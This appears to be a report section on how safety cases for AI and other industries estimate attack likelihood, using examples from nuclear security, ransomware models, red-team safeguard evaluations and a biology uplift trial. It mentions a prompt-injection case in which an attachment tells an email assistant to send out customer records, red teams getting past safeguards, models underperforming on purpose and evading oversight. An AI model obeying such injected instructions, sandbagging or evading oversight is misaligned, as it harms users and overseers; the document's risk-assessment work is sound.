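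No laboratory can test a nuclear weapon a billion times, so designers rely mostly on features with predictable behaviour. They enclose the parts needed for detonation in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Switches called stronglinks open the barrier only for a particular pattern of long and short pulses, which designers choose so that lightning or static won't reproduce it. Components called weaklinks are also necessary for detonation, and they break at fairly low levels of heat or shock. If the weapon is in a burning aircraft, the weaklink should fail before the stronglink does, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

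The Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014), a manual on nuclear weapon system safety, has separate standards for inadvertent and deliberate unauthorized arming or launch. For deliberate unauthorized acts, the department requires controls but sets no numerical limit. A permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon system, prevents arming until someone enters the right code. Some weapons have systems that destroy critical components if anyone tampers with them. Under the two-person rule, at least two screened people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong.

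Calculated probabilities for these controls mean little. Someone guessing a six-digit code has a 1 in a million chance per try, but someone who has learned the code succeeds every time. Similarly, suppose that 1 in 1,000 screened officers would misuse a weapon (an invented figure). If two officers were independent, the chance that both would do so would be 1 in a million, but a disloyal officer can recruit or threaten a colleague. Multiplying the officers' probabilities is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two valves that one saboteur can reach.

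A control also protects nothing if the people who run it defeat it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and prominent critic of American nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that commanders had for years kept the launch codes for Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, an inspection that checked only whether the locks were installed would have missed the problem.

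Weaver notes in *One in a Million Given the Accident* that there has never been an accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation, though there have been numerous accidents and close calls. Weaver also suggests that the mature methods of nuclear weapon safety could help strengthen security. They probably could for the barriers and switches, but it is harder to see how they would help with the officers.

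### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices follow an international standard, ISO 14971, under which they estimate the probability and severity of harm from ordinary malfunctions. For attacks, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) states in its cybersecurity guidance for new devices, finalised in 2023 and since revised, that historical data and modelling cannot establish how likely a security incident is. Manufacturers should instead assess exploitability, meaning how easily somebody could make use of a weakness. A pump that accepts commands from anyone on the hospital's wireless network is highly exploitable, but less so if the attacker has to open the case and connect a cable.

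Some evidence about exploitability, such as whether hackers are sharing a working method, appears only after release. Before release, the FDA lets a manufacturer either assume the worst case and add protections or justify a lower estimate. After release, it suggests considering exploitability together with the severity of the possible injury to decide whether the risk is under control.

In 2017 the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Researchers had found that someone nearby with commercially available equipment could send commands to the devices and drain the battery or change the heart's pacing, although the FDA knew of no patient whom an attacker had harmed. Going by earlier updates, the update would completely disable about 0.003% of the devices, or roughly 14. Doctors thus had an estimate of how often the update would disable a pacemaker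 but only a description of the attack, so they could not compare the two risks numerically. The FDA advised patients and doctors to discuss the update at the next regular visit.

Some computer security specialists think that ease of exploitation is not enough to assess risk. FIRST, the organisation that maintains the most widely used scoring system for software weaknesses, cautions that the basic score measures severity, not risk. It separately publishes daily estimates of the probability that attackers will exploit each known weakness within 30 days. Those estimates draw on observed attacks against common software, so they are of limited use for a pacemaker, but they show that the probability of exploitation can be estimated for at least some software.

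### Industrial control systems

Factories, water works and power grids use computers to open valves and switch machines, and two families of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover what can go wrong. IEC 61508 deals with malfunctions and grades safety equipment by how often it fails. Equipment at its third level, if people need it only occasionally, must fail on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 occasions. IEC 62443 deals with attacks and grades protection by the attacker:

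| Security level | Attacker the system should resist |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources, knowledge of control systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | The same skills and methods, with extensive resources and high motivation |

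Although the two scales look alike, an engineer can't convert one into the other, because level 3 for malfunctions is a range of probabilities, while level 3 for security describes an attacker.

The standard turns each description of an attacker into required features. At level 1 a system must check who its users are, and at level 2 it must identify each one individually. Level 3 adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a separate device, for anyone connecting from an untrusted network, and level 4 requires it on every network. An assessor can confirm that a system has these features without observing an attack. But the claim that the level 3 features would stop a level 3 attacker rests on the judgement of the committee that wrote the list. A test team can copy an attacker's tools and knowledge, but it is hard to see how it could copy "moderate motivation".

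Plant owners also consider likelihood when they choose a security level. Under IEC 62443-3-2, the part of the standard on risk assessment, they judge how likely a threat is before any protection and how bad the outcome would be, then set the target level accordingly. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, by Jens Braband, a railway safety engineer at Siemens, found systematic flaws in the scoring method of a draft of that part. Such scores are ranks, so a 4 for likelihood need not mean twice as likely as a 2, and arithmetic on them can give a precise-looking but meaningless answer. Leaving out the probability would have been more honest than multiplying ranks in its place.

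### Chemical plants

American accident rules for chemical plants focus more on the consequences of a bad release than on its likely frequency. The Environmental Protection Agency makes operators model a worst case, in which the largest vessel of a toxic gas empties within ten minutes, as well as releases that are more likely. Operators do not have to meet a numerical limit on how often releases occur.

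From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security ran a separate programme to protect against attacks, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. It sorted high-risk sites into four tiers and applied 18 "risk-based performance standards" more strictly to the higher tiers. One standard required sites to detect and delay attackers long enough for someone to stop them. The law barred the department from rejecting a plan just because it lacked a particular security measure, so a plant could choose between a thicker fence and more guards.

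In 2013 GAO reported that the department's method for sorting sites into tiers took no account of how vulnerable each site was. It also ignored threat for the roughly 90% of sites that were in the programme because of possible theft. The tiers rested mainly on how many people an attack might kill. The department later reworked the method to include threat and vulnerability, so a kind of likelihood came back in here too. The programme's legal authority lapsed on 28 July 2023, when it covered about 3,200 sites, and the department could no longer inspect them or enforce their plans.

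The lapse matters more for a performance standard than it would for a list of features, because someone with authority and information about attackers has to judge whether a site delays them for "long enough". If a plant's operator is left to judge its own plan, it has an obvious interest in finding the plan adequate.

### What a safety case can claim with each substitute

These fields use four substitutes for the probability of an attack, often in combination:

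| Substitute | Example | What a safety case can claim | How the claim can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required feature | Separated flight systems | The feature is present and passes its test | The attack goes around the feature |
| Named attacker | IEC 62443 security level 3 | An attacker with these means would fail | A stronger attacker comes, or the features don't stop the one described |
| Ease of exploitation | Pacemaker radio link | No known weakness is easy to use | Someone finds a new weakness or makes a hard one easy |
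| Performance standard | Delay at a chemical plant | The defence achieves a stated result | The test or the judge is too lenient |

A safety case has to name an attacker for its top claim to be about safety in the sense that Buhl and colleagues require, because the claim must identify who would fail to cause harm. A protective feature on its own supports a narrower claim about compliance. If the attacker is a criminal gang that wants a model's weights, the equivalent of the two-person rule is that no employee can export a copy alone. The developer can prove that this control exists and works, but it still has to argue that the gang could not bribe two employees.

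Exploitability is the easiest of the four to include in a risk calculation because it directly affects the chance that an attempt succeeds, but none of the four gives the number of attempts.

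## The case for estimating the likelihood of attack

A developer that doesn't estimate how many people will try to misuse or steal its model still has to decide whether to release the model and how much to spend on protecting it. Good decisions depend on that number, so each decision implies some view of it. Supporters of estimation think the developer should state that view so that other people can challenge it.

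### The number behind a decision

In the earlier invented example, each attempt had a 1 in 100 chance of causing $50 million in harm. A new safeguard that halved that chance would prevent $250,000 of expected harm per attempt. If it cost $5 million a year, it would pay for itself at 20 attempts a year. A developer that buys it is acting as if there will be at least 20 attempts, and one that declines is acting as if there will be fewer, even if neither has ever thought about the number.

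The decision reveals only a limit, and other motives could explain it. A developer might expect 50 attempts a year and still decline, because it would be paying to prevent harm to other people. Outsiders can't tell from the decision alone whether the developer expects few attacks or is indifferent to the victims, but they could if it published its estimate. This is probably the best reason to ask for a number, because it applies even when the number is rough.

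A developer might instead buy the safeguard because a rule requires it, without holding any view about attackers. In that case, whoever wrote the rule made the judgement, as the NRC did when it wrote its design basis threat.

### What a stated estimate allows

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, by Chloé Touzet and eight colleagues, divides risk modelling into two tasks. Analysts first build scenarios that trace the steps from a source of danger to a harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is. According to the paper, scenarios without estimates "cannot support real decision-making trade-offs". This seems too strong for cheap precautions, which may be worth taking at almost any plausible rate of attack, but it is hard to dispute when a developer has the resources to deal with only one of two dangers.

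Comparing two risks requires an estimate of how often each attack will be attempted, as well as how much harm each attempt is expected to cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model could help with fraud or with attacks on the electricity grid. Each fraud attempt causes $20,000 of expected harm, and each grid attempt causes $5 million, 250 times as much. If there are 1,000 fraud attempts a year and one grid attempt every ten years, fraud causes $20 million of expected harm a year and grid attacks cause $500,000.

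The British government already compares risks in this way. Its National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues reproduce in part, plots dangers as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on one chart, in bands of likelihood and impact. The bands are coarse, but to use them the government must commit to an estimate of how likely an attack is.

An estimate also shows which assumption matters most. If a developer knows the damage from an attack to within a factor of two but the attempt rate only to within a factor of ten, it should probably research the attempt rate next. Estimating each step of an attack separately shows where AI helps the attacker most, and so where a defence would be most useful.

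Other people can check a number, too. If a developer predicts that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyber attacks, almost any outcome is consistent with the prediction. Murray and colleagues contrast this with a prediction that damage will rise tenfold. If consistent yearly records show no increase, that is strong evidence against the risk model behind the prediction, and the analysts can check its components to find the mistake.

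Analysts can estimate a likelihood without choosing a single figure. Touzet and colleagues describe a scale of six levels that the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell proposed in 1996. At the lowest level, the analyst only identifies the danger. At the next three, the analyst describes the worst case, then a plausible upper limit, then a best estimate. At the fifth, the analyst draws a curve giving the probability of every size of loss, and at the sixth, a set of these curves that shows how much the experts disagree. A design basis threat is near the bottom of this scale. A developer could move up a level or two without claiming to know the attempt rate precisely.

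The authors caution that people give too much weight to figures, especially precise-looking ones, and that every estimate involves judgement. They don't claim that numerical estimates are more accurate than verbal ones.

Their appeal to other industries is less persuasive for deliberate acts than it looks. They surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, found that each combines fixed requirements with probabilities, and recommend the same for AI. But nuclear and aviation regulators mostly use probabilities for accidents rather than attacks. Cybersecurity and finance are better precedents, because theft and fraud happen often enough to leave records.

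Touzet and colleagues also argue that a safety case cannot replace a risk model. Someone writing a safety case looks for the minimum evidence needed to argue credibly that a system is safe, and so has no particular reason to search for every way it could cause harm. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's concern that a convincing argument can hide scenarios nobody examined. They propose building the risk model separately and using it as evidence in the safety case, for example to support a claim that the developer has identified and estimated all the main dangers. Independent experts would audit the developer's model, and a regulator would compare the results with a limit set in advance.

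### Measuring the effort that safeguards add

Clymer and colleagues show how a safety case could include an attempt rate. Developers already hire red teams, people who try to get past a model's safeguards, but a red team's result is hard to use by itself. If the team needed 40 hours to obtain a dangerous answer, the developer still doesn't know whether 40 hours would deter the people it is worried about. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the paper as one way to connect such results to decisions about release.

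Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Each red-team member then tries to get useful answers to as many as possible. Graders score every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. This gives a curve for each person showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given amount of time.

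Red-team members who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses, so the developer doesn't ban them during the test. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. The size of the penalty is based on a separate team's measurements of how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to estimate the delay for any number of requests.

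Several choices make the estimate cautious. Red-team members are more skilled than the average novice and have at least as many resources. They can also tackle the requests in any order, whereas someone carrying out a real plan would need particular answers at particular stages. Contractors earn a bonus for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the company, so they gain nothing by letting the model pass.

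### From time lost to expected deaths

The calculation that turns this delay into a risk is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Experts estimate *a*, the number of attempts a year, and *D*, the damage from each success. They also estimate how long novices persist before giving up, written as a distribution *f(t)*, and the chance *p(t)* that someone who has spent time *t* succeeds. The yearly risk is then:

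risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many novices persist for each length of time. The developer calculates the risk in a world with the safeguarded model and in a world with no AI model, and the uplift is the difference:

uplift = a × D × ∫ [p_safeguarded(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

The published formula for the world without AI uses the success curve for a model with no safeguards. This must be a misprint, because the paper defines a separate curve for the world without AI, and the formula as printed would give a negative uplift for any safeguard that worked. The version above uses that separate curve.

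The red team's results are used to calculate the safeguarded curve. Suppose a novice could get a certain set of answers from a model without safeguards in 60 days, and evading the safeguards would add 120 days. The novice would then have the same chance of success on day 180 as they would have had on day 60 without safeguards. The safeguards lower the risk because many people give up before day 180.

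In this example, where all the numbers are invented, nine in ten novices give up after a month and the others continue for six months.

| | Chance of success after one month | Chance of success after six months | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Model with safeguards | 0% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Model without safeguards | 1% | 12% | 2.1% |

If there are 10 attempts a year and each success kills 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 100 a year without the model and 300 with the safeguarded model, an uplift of 200. Without safeguards the uplift would be 2,000, so in this example the safeguards prevent 1,800 expected deaths a year.

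Suppose the experts are wrong about the number of attempts. At one attempt every ten years, the uplift is 2 deaths a year, and at 100 attempts a year it is 2,000. The uplift per attempt is 20 deaths in every case. A developer that knows only the uplift per attempt can compare two safeguards, but it can't tell whether its model stays below a limit of, for example, 100 additional deaths a year. The model would stay below that limit at four attempts a year (80 deaths) and exceed it at six (120 deaths).

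Clymer and colleagues set their limit as an expected amount of harm, with deaths per year as one possible unit, so they have to estimate how often people will attempt an attack. Their safety case supports this attempt rate only with "expert assessment". It multiplies the rate by red-team measurements, which are far more detailed than the evidence for the rate.

The model also leaves out the possibility that AI could increase the number of attempts. It uses the same number with and without AI, on the assumption that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. But a helpful assistant might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. If it raised the number of attempts in the example from 10 to 15 a year, the expected deaths with AI would rise from 300 to 450 and the uplift from 200 to 350. The chance of success per attempt would stay the same, so an analyst who looked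 only at what follows an attempt would miss the additional 150 expected deaths.

A stated attempt rate also lets a developer simulate an emergency. In one simulation, novices start at random times, and then somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. The risk takes three months to reach the limit, because novices need time to use the answers they can now get. A developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month would therefore act in time. The simulation assumes that the published jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts, which is doubtful. If it did, the risk would reach the limit sooner.

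The paper describes its calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argues that such a model is generally better than none. It also warns that if a developer picks the pessimistic value for every input, the model may raise so many false alarms that people stop paying attention to it.

### Estimating attempts from criminal records

Unlike mass-casualty attacks, many kinds of cybercrime are common enough to study. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack, from amateurs diverting a company's invoice payments to a state service stealing aircraft designs. The models use the same three factors as the formula for expected harm. They take the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that includes stages such as getting in, gaining more permissions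 and moving to other machines.

Their model of ransomware attacks on small firms shows how an analyst might estimate the number of attackers. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Large criminal operators rent it out to smaller gangs, called affiliates, and one operator had 193 of them at its peak. The authors assume that three big operators have 150 affiliates each and five smaller ones have 50 each, which makes 700. They then narrow the number down:

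- About a third, rounded to 200, are groups of around ten people.
- About 40% of those, or 80, attack firms of the relevant size.
- About 40% of those, or 32, both steal and lock the victim's data.
- About 29% of those, or roughly 10, get in through a flaw in software that is exposed to the internet.

The number of gangs could be anywhere from 1 to 40, depending on how pessimistic or optimistic the fractions used to estimate it are. Each gang makes an estimated 200 attempts a year, of which 6.4% succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million in ransom and recovery. For ten gangs, that comes to about $102 million a year before any help from AI.

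The authors checked these figures against other evidence. The figures imply that each gang member takes in about $210,000 a year before costs, which the authors find plausible. If all the affiliates earned at that rate, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. A company that traces cryptocurrency counted $813 million for 2024. The agreement is reasonably good for an estimate that starts with assumed numbers of affiliates, although mistakes in two of the fractions could cancel out. The check is possible only because ransomware gangs attack and get paid thousands of times a year.

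### Adding AI to the estimates

The paper uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to estimate how AI changes these figures. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 based on real software flaws. The paper ranks the tasks by difficulty and selects five from each benchmark. Experts then estimate how each part of the ransomware model would change if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given level. When a new AI model comes out, anyone can test it and look up the estimates for its level without consulting the experts again.

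Of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached, nine took part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their answers online, with professional forecasters as moderators, and estimated again. A single attack type required 50 such judgements per person, so the study used human estimates only for ransomware against small firms. For the other eight attack types, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered as five different imaginary specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible results.

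A computer then draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which gives a spread of possible yearly losses. For seven of the nine attack types, expected losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. Amateur invoice fraud had the largest increase, mainly because AI could write personalised emails and research the victims. Expected losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated specialists reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but the paper also attributes part of the fall to the specialists' ranges, which were narrower than those in the original data.

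The results for ransomware against small firms are very uncertain. With the AI of October 2025, the simulated specialists' estimates imply yearly losses of between about $9 million and $1.7 billion, a 200-fold range that covers only the middle 90% of results.

| Part of the estimate | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
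| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.4% | 15% | 34 |
| Total yearly loss | $9 million | $1.7 billion | 200 |

At least for ransomware, there is little reason to single out the attempt rate as too uncertain to estimate, which is the usual argument for leaving it out. In the ransomware model, the chance of success is more uncertain than the number of gangs or the number of attempts per gang. Across their models, Murray and colleagues found that all the parts contributed to the overall uncertainty to a similar degree. The human specialists, however, disagreed more about quantities such as the number of gangs than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas a guess about the number of gangs has no upper limit.

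### What the modellers say their figures can't do

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present, and think comparisons between scenarios are more useful. This is awkward for a project justified mainly by the claim that decision-makers need numbers. Several of their reasons would apply to any estimate of this kind.

Data on attacks is poor, because victims hide attacks, criminals don't publish their failures, and figures older than a year may be out of date. The models don't include improvements in defence. They also handle rare disasters badly, because the specialists estimated averages, and a few enormous losses could account for much of the true average. And if nobody has yet attempted a certain kind of attack, such as an unskilled hacker's attack on a uranium processing plant, the starting number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by the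 effect of AI still gives zero.

The nine risk models also don't add up to an estimate of total risk. Each type of attack is a combination of attacker, target and method, and the categories used allow 560 combinations. Most are implausible, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up breadth to get enough detail. A developer trying to show that its AI model stays below an overall risk limit would have to argue that the missing scenarios add little, and the nine risk models provide no evidence for that. The complaint that safety cases leave scenarios unexamined therefore applies to risk models as well.

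The models also treat the number of attackers and their chance of success as unrelated, although a method that works better will presumably attract more criminals. And they assume that attackers can use the AI without any safeguards. The authors defend this by arguing that determined people could still get past the safeguards of leading AI models in 2025, and they suggest adding the chance of doing so as another factor. That chance is close to what Clymer and colleagues measure with their red team. A full estimate for one AI model would need both that measurement and the work on how many attackers there are, and neither project has combined them.

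The estimation method has had only limited testing. To see whether reviewers would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues sent one specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The specialist objected to all three, which is a good sign, but the test involved only one person. The results from simulated specialists are less reassuring. For ransomware against small firms, their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human group expected much larger increases in total losses, in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated specialists expected.

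Future attack records could help settle which group's estimates are closer. One of Murray and colleagues' ransomware models predicts that attacks per gang will rise once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they say the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. The simulated specialists' most likely figure is about 250 attempts a year per gang, compared with 200 before AI. An increase of that size would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in ransomware attacks, but one as large as the human group's estimates imply should be easier to see.

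## The case for estimating only what follows an attempt

Ransomware attacks are frequent enough that people can eventually check their estimates against records. Nobody has such records for theft of model weights, or for attempts to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. For acts like these, some security engineers don't estimate the number of attempts. They assume that somebody tries, then estimate the conditional risk, which combines the chance that the attempt succeeds with the harm that would follow.

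A design basis threat also assumes an attack, but an operator who meets it shows only that the described attacker would fail. A conditional estimate gives the probability that an attack would fail, so a regulator can ask for 95% instead of 80%. Much of the method comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons and their security.

### Why some engineers leave out the attack rate

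*Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)* (Wyss, 2022) says that to estimate the probability of an attack, an analyst has to predict whether a group exists that wants what the attack would achieve, and whether it will find a weakness, obtain the tools and skills, accept the cost and the chance of failure, and prefer this target to every other. A leaked floor plan or a better lock at another site could change the estimate overnight.

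The attack rate also depends on the defences. Attackers, unlike pipes and valves, choose targets partly by their chance of success, so a new fence changes both the attack rate and the chance of success, and the analyst has to estimate both again. Wyss quotes the risk analyst Anthony Cox, who thinks the likelihood of attack should be "an output from a security risk analysis, not an input to it". Norman Rasmussen, who led the 1975 study that first calculated the risk of a whole reactor, said a year later that the same procedures would not work for security.

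Wyss sees some uses for an attack rate. Fresh intelligence about a particular target can justify extra guards this week, and a rough rate may help compare very different dangers. Wyss objects to basing long-term decisions on a figure that could be badly wrong within a year.

### Interrupting an attacker and stopping one

Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a text for an international training course, splits a successful defence into two parts. Guards must first interrupt the attackers, meaning that enough guards arrive before the attackers finish. The guards must then stop the attackers by capturing them, killing them or making them flee.

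effectiveness = chance of interrupting the attacker × chance of stopping them once interrupted

An alarm counts towards interruption only if it goes off early enough for guards to arrive before the attackers finish. In the earlier example of a pump room, guards needed four minutes to reach their positions. An alarm on the outer fence is useful because it goes off six minutes before the attackers finish, but an alarm on the last door leaves only two minutes. Engineers call the last alarm that still leaves enough time the critical detection point, and they do not count any alarm after it.

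Sandia National Laboratories' *Security Effectiveness Analysis Overview* (2015) adds the harm:

conditional risk = (1 − effectiveness) × consequence

In its example, the consequence is 0.9, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. An effectiveness of 0.78 then gives a conditional risk of about 0.2, and reducing the risk to 0.05 requires an effectiveness of about 0.94. The formula has no term for how often anyone attacks.

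The same document illustrates how estimating effectiveness differs from requiring features. A building's security officer wants to know whether to lock an outside door on the 28th floor. A company rule that covers doors below the 20th floor gives an answer, but no reason to think it is right. An engineer estimating effectiveness has to ask what is in the building, who might want it, and how that person would reach the 28th floor.

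### Working the formula for stolen weights

Suppose a thief breaks into a developer's network to copy a model's weights, and the security team needs two hours (an invented figure) to react to an alarm.

| Alarm | Time the thief still needs | Chance of detecting an outside thief | Chance with an insider's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to the company network | 3 days | 0.5 | 0 |
| Log-in to the server holding the weights | 12 hours | 0.6 | 0 |
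| Unusual outgoing traffic as copying starts | 10 hours | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Review of transfer records the next day | None | Too late to count | Too late to count |

The chance that the outside thief gets past all three useful alarms is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1, so the chance of interruption is 0.9. Suppose the team then cuts the thief off 8 times in 10, and fails the other times because the thief has a second connection that nobody finds in time. The effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so 28% of theft attempts succeed.

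An employee now helps the thief by switching off two of the alarms and making the traffic alarm less sensitive. The chance of interruption falls to 0.3 and the effectiveness to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so 76% of attempts succeed.

The figure of 0.9 came from multiplying three chances of going undetected, which assumes that the alarms fail independently. That may be roughly right for an outsider, but an insider can defeat several layers with one set of administrator permissions. An insider on the response team might also lower the chance of stopping the thief. If that chance fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the effectiveness would be 0.12.

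The 2007 text rates a site by its effectiveness on the weakest route, because an attacker can choose that route. By that rule, this developer's effectiveness is 0.24 if the safety case covers insiders, however good its defence against everyone else.

The calculation is also cruder than it looks. The course uses it because full simulations take too long to teach, and describes multiplying two separately estimated figures for a route as a "now-discredited" method. The chance of stopping a thief depends on when the alarm sounded, which a single figure of 0.8 doesn't reflect. A team with three days to act will do better than one with ten hours.

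### Insiders who set off no alarms

The training text has an example in which five kinds of people try to sabotage a reactor from its control room. The chance of detection is 99.5% for a visitor, 91% for a manager or a guard, 50% for a technician, and 10% for a reactor operator, who has good reason to be in the room. These are teaching figures, but they show that one number for "the insider" would mean little.

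Duggan and Scharmer, in *New Approach for Analyzing the Insider Threat*, explain that the usual method gives an insider a detection probability of zero, and no delay, at every door the insider may normally use. They propose a method that doesn't produce a probability, because defences against insiders consist largely of procedures, such as the two-person rule, that nobody can test often enough to get a reliable success rate. The analyst instead lists who has access to each target and checks that technical barriers and procedures together prevent any one person from acting unobserved.

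That is close to requiring protective features. For outside attackers, an engineer who doesn't know the attack rate can use a tested chance of success instead. For insiders, the engineer may not have that figure either.

### Scoring a defence by simulation

Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Nuclear Security*, report a pilot study at the Monticello nuclear plant that estimated both factors together. A contractor built a computer model of the site, and the owner, Xcel Energy, supplied attack scenarios that fitted the design basis threat. In each run, the software works out by chance whether a guard notices an intruder, whether either of them fires, and whether the shot hits. The analysts aimed for up to 250 runs of each scenario and counted the runs in which the attackers failed. They then applied a small penalty for limited testing:

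effectiveness ≈ (wins ÷ runs) × (1 − 1 ÷ (2 × √runs))

A defence that wins all 250 runs scores 96.8%. For fewer than 33 live exercises, the analyst calculates (wins + 0.5) ÷ (exercises + 1) and multiplies the result by the chance of detection. If an AI developer applied that rule after a hired team had tried to break in three times and failed each time, it could claim at most 87.5%.

Pickrell and colleagues want the NRC to set a minimum score. A plant that stayed above it could change its security without a lengthy review. They present this as a way to save money as well as to measure security. Their pilot did not cover the likelihood of an attack or its consequences, so the score is only the first half of a conditional risk.

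The proposal builds on the US government's process for its nuclear weapons sites, which averages the scores from several scenarios. An average can hide the weakness an attacker looks for. If a site scores 95% in five scenarios and 45% in a sixth, the average is about 87%, but a well-informed attacker will choose the sixth.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending email. It first discards attackers who have no credible motive or no way in, then rates how likely each remaining attacker is to succeed against the controls in place. In its example, a one-person booking business uses an assistant that reads customers' emails, and a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment telling the assistant to send out other customers' records.

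Running the assistant's commands in an isolated environment without network access left the risk at the top of the scale, because the assistant could still leak the records through its own messages. Limiting whom it could email and removing suspicious links from its replies reduced the risk to moderate. The ratings are expert judgements on coarse scales. The method calls them "likelihood", but after the initial screening they describe only whether an attempt would work.

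### Arguments that a model gives no help

The simplest conditional argument, which safety researchers call an inability argument, is that an AI model would not improve even a determined attacker's chances of success. A developer who can show this doesn't need the attempt rate in the uplift model described earlier, because any number of attempts multiplied by zero uplift gives zero added risk.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a safety case for cyberattacks. Its sample claim is that a model cannot raise a technically minded non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. It then picks test tasks that stand in for the real work,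 such as breaking into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Experiments with people at each skill level, working without the model, would show which test score corresponds to real help.

The developer must also show that its testers tried hard enough. A model may do badly because nobody gave it the right tools or further training, or because it underperforms on purpose. The template lists other ways the argument could fail, including a developer choosing tasks its model happens to be bad at.

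Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that future work should cover AI that makes attacks larger or more frequent, as well as AI that makes attackers more skilled. A model that wrote fraudulent emails no better than a criminal does, but a thousand times faster, might pass every safety test that measures only skill. The argument can leave out the attempt rate only if the model does not change that rate.

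In 2024 developers relied largely on inability arguments, stated or implied. These have since become much harder to make, and Murray and colleagues' estimates for cyberattacks already conflict with them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks a Google DeepMind safety case about a model that might evade its developer's oversight. The original rested on inability, but the new version relies heavily on controls and other safeguards. It also lists objections that would defeat an inability argument on its own, such as that an AI might use strategies no human would think of. The paper says there is a strong case for removing the inability part.

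*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of the replacement. The developer concedes that the model could cause serious harm, but argues that restrictions prevent this, that nobody will modify the model to get around them, and that nobody will steal its weights. These claims are still about what happens when somebody tries, but they are more demanding, because the argument about misuse now includes the 28% or 76% from the theft example.

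### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

If a model's help falls between "no help" and "dangerous help", a developer can try to measure how much it helps. In early 2025, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was unclear whether a beginner could use that knowledge to do laboratory work successfully.

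Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

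Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

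This does not prove that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made completing the three core tasks 1.3 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35 times. At the top of that range, a 6.6% success rate would rise to about 15.5%.

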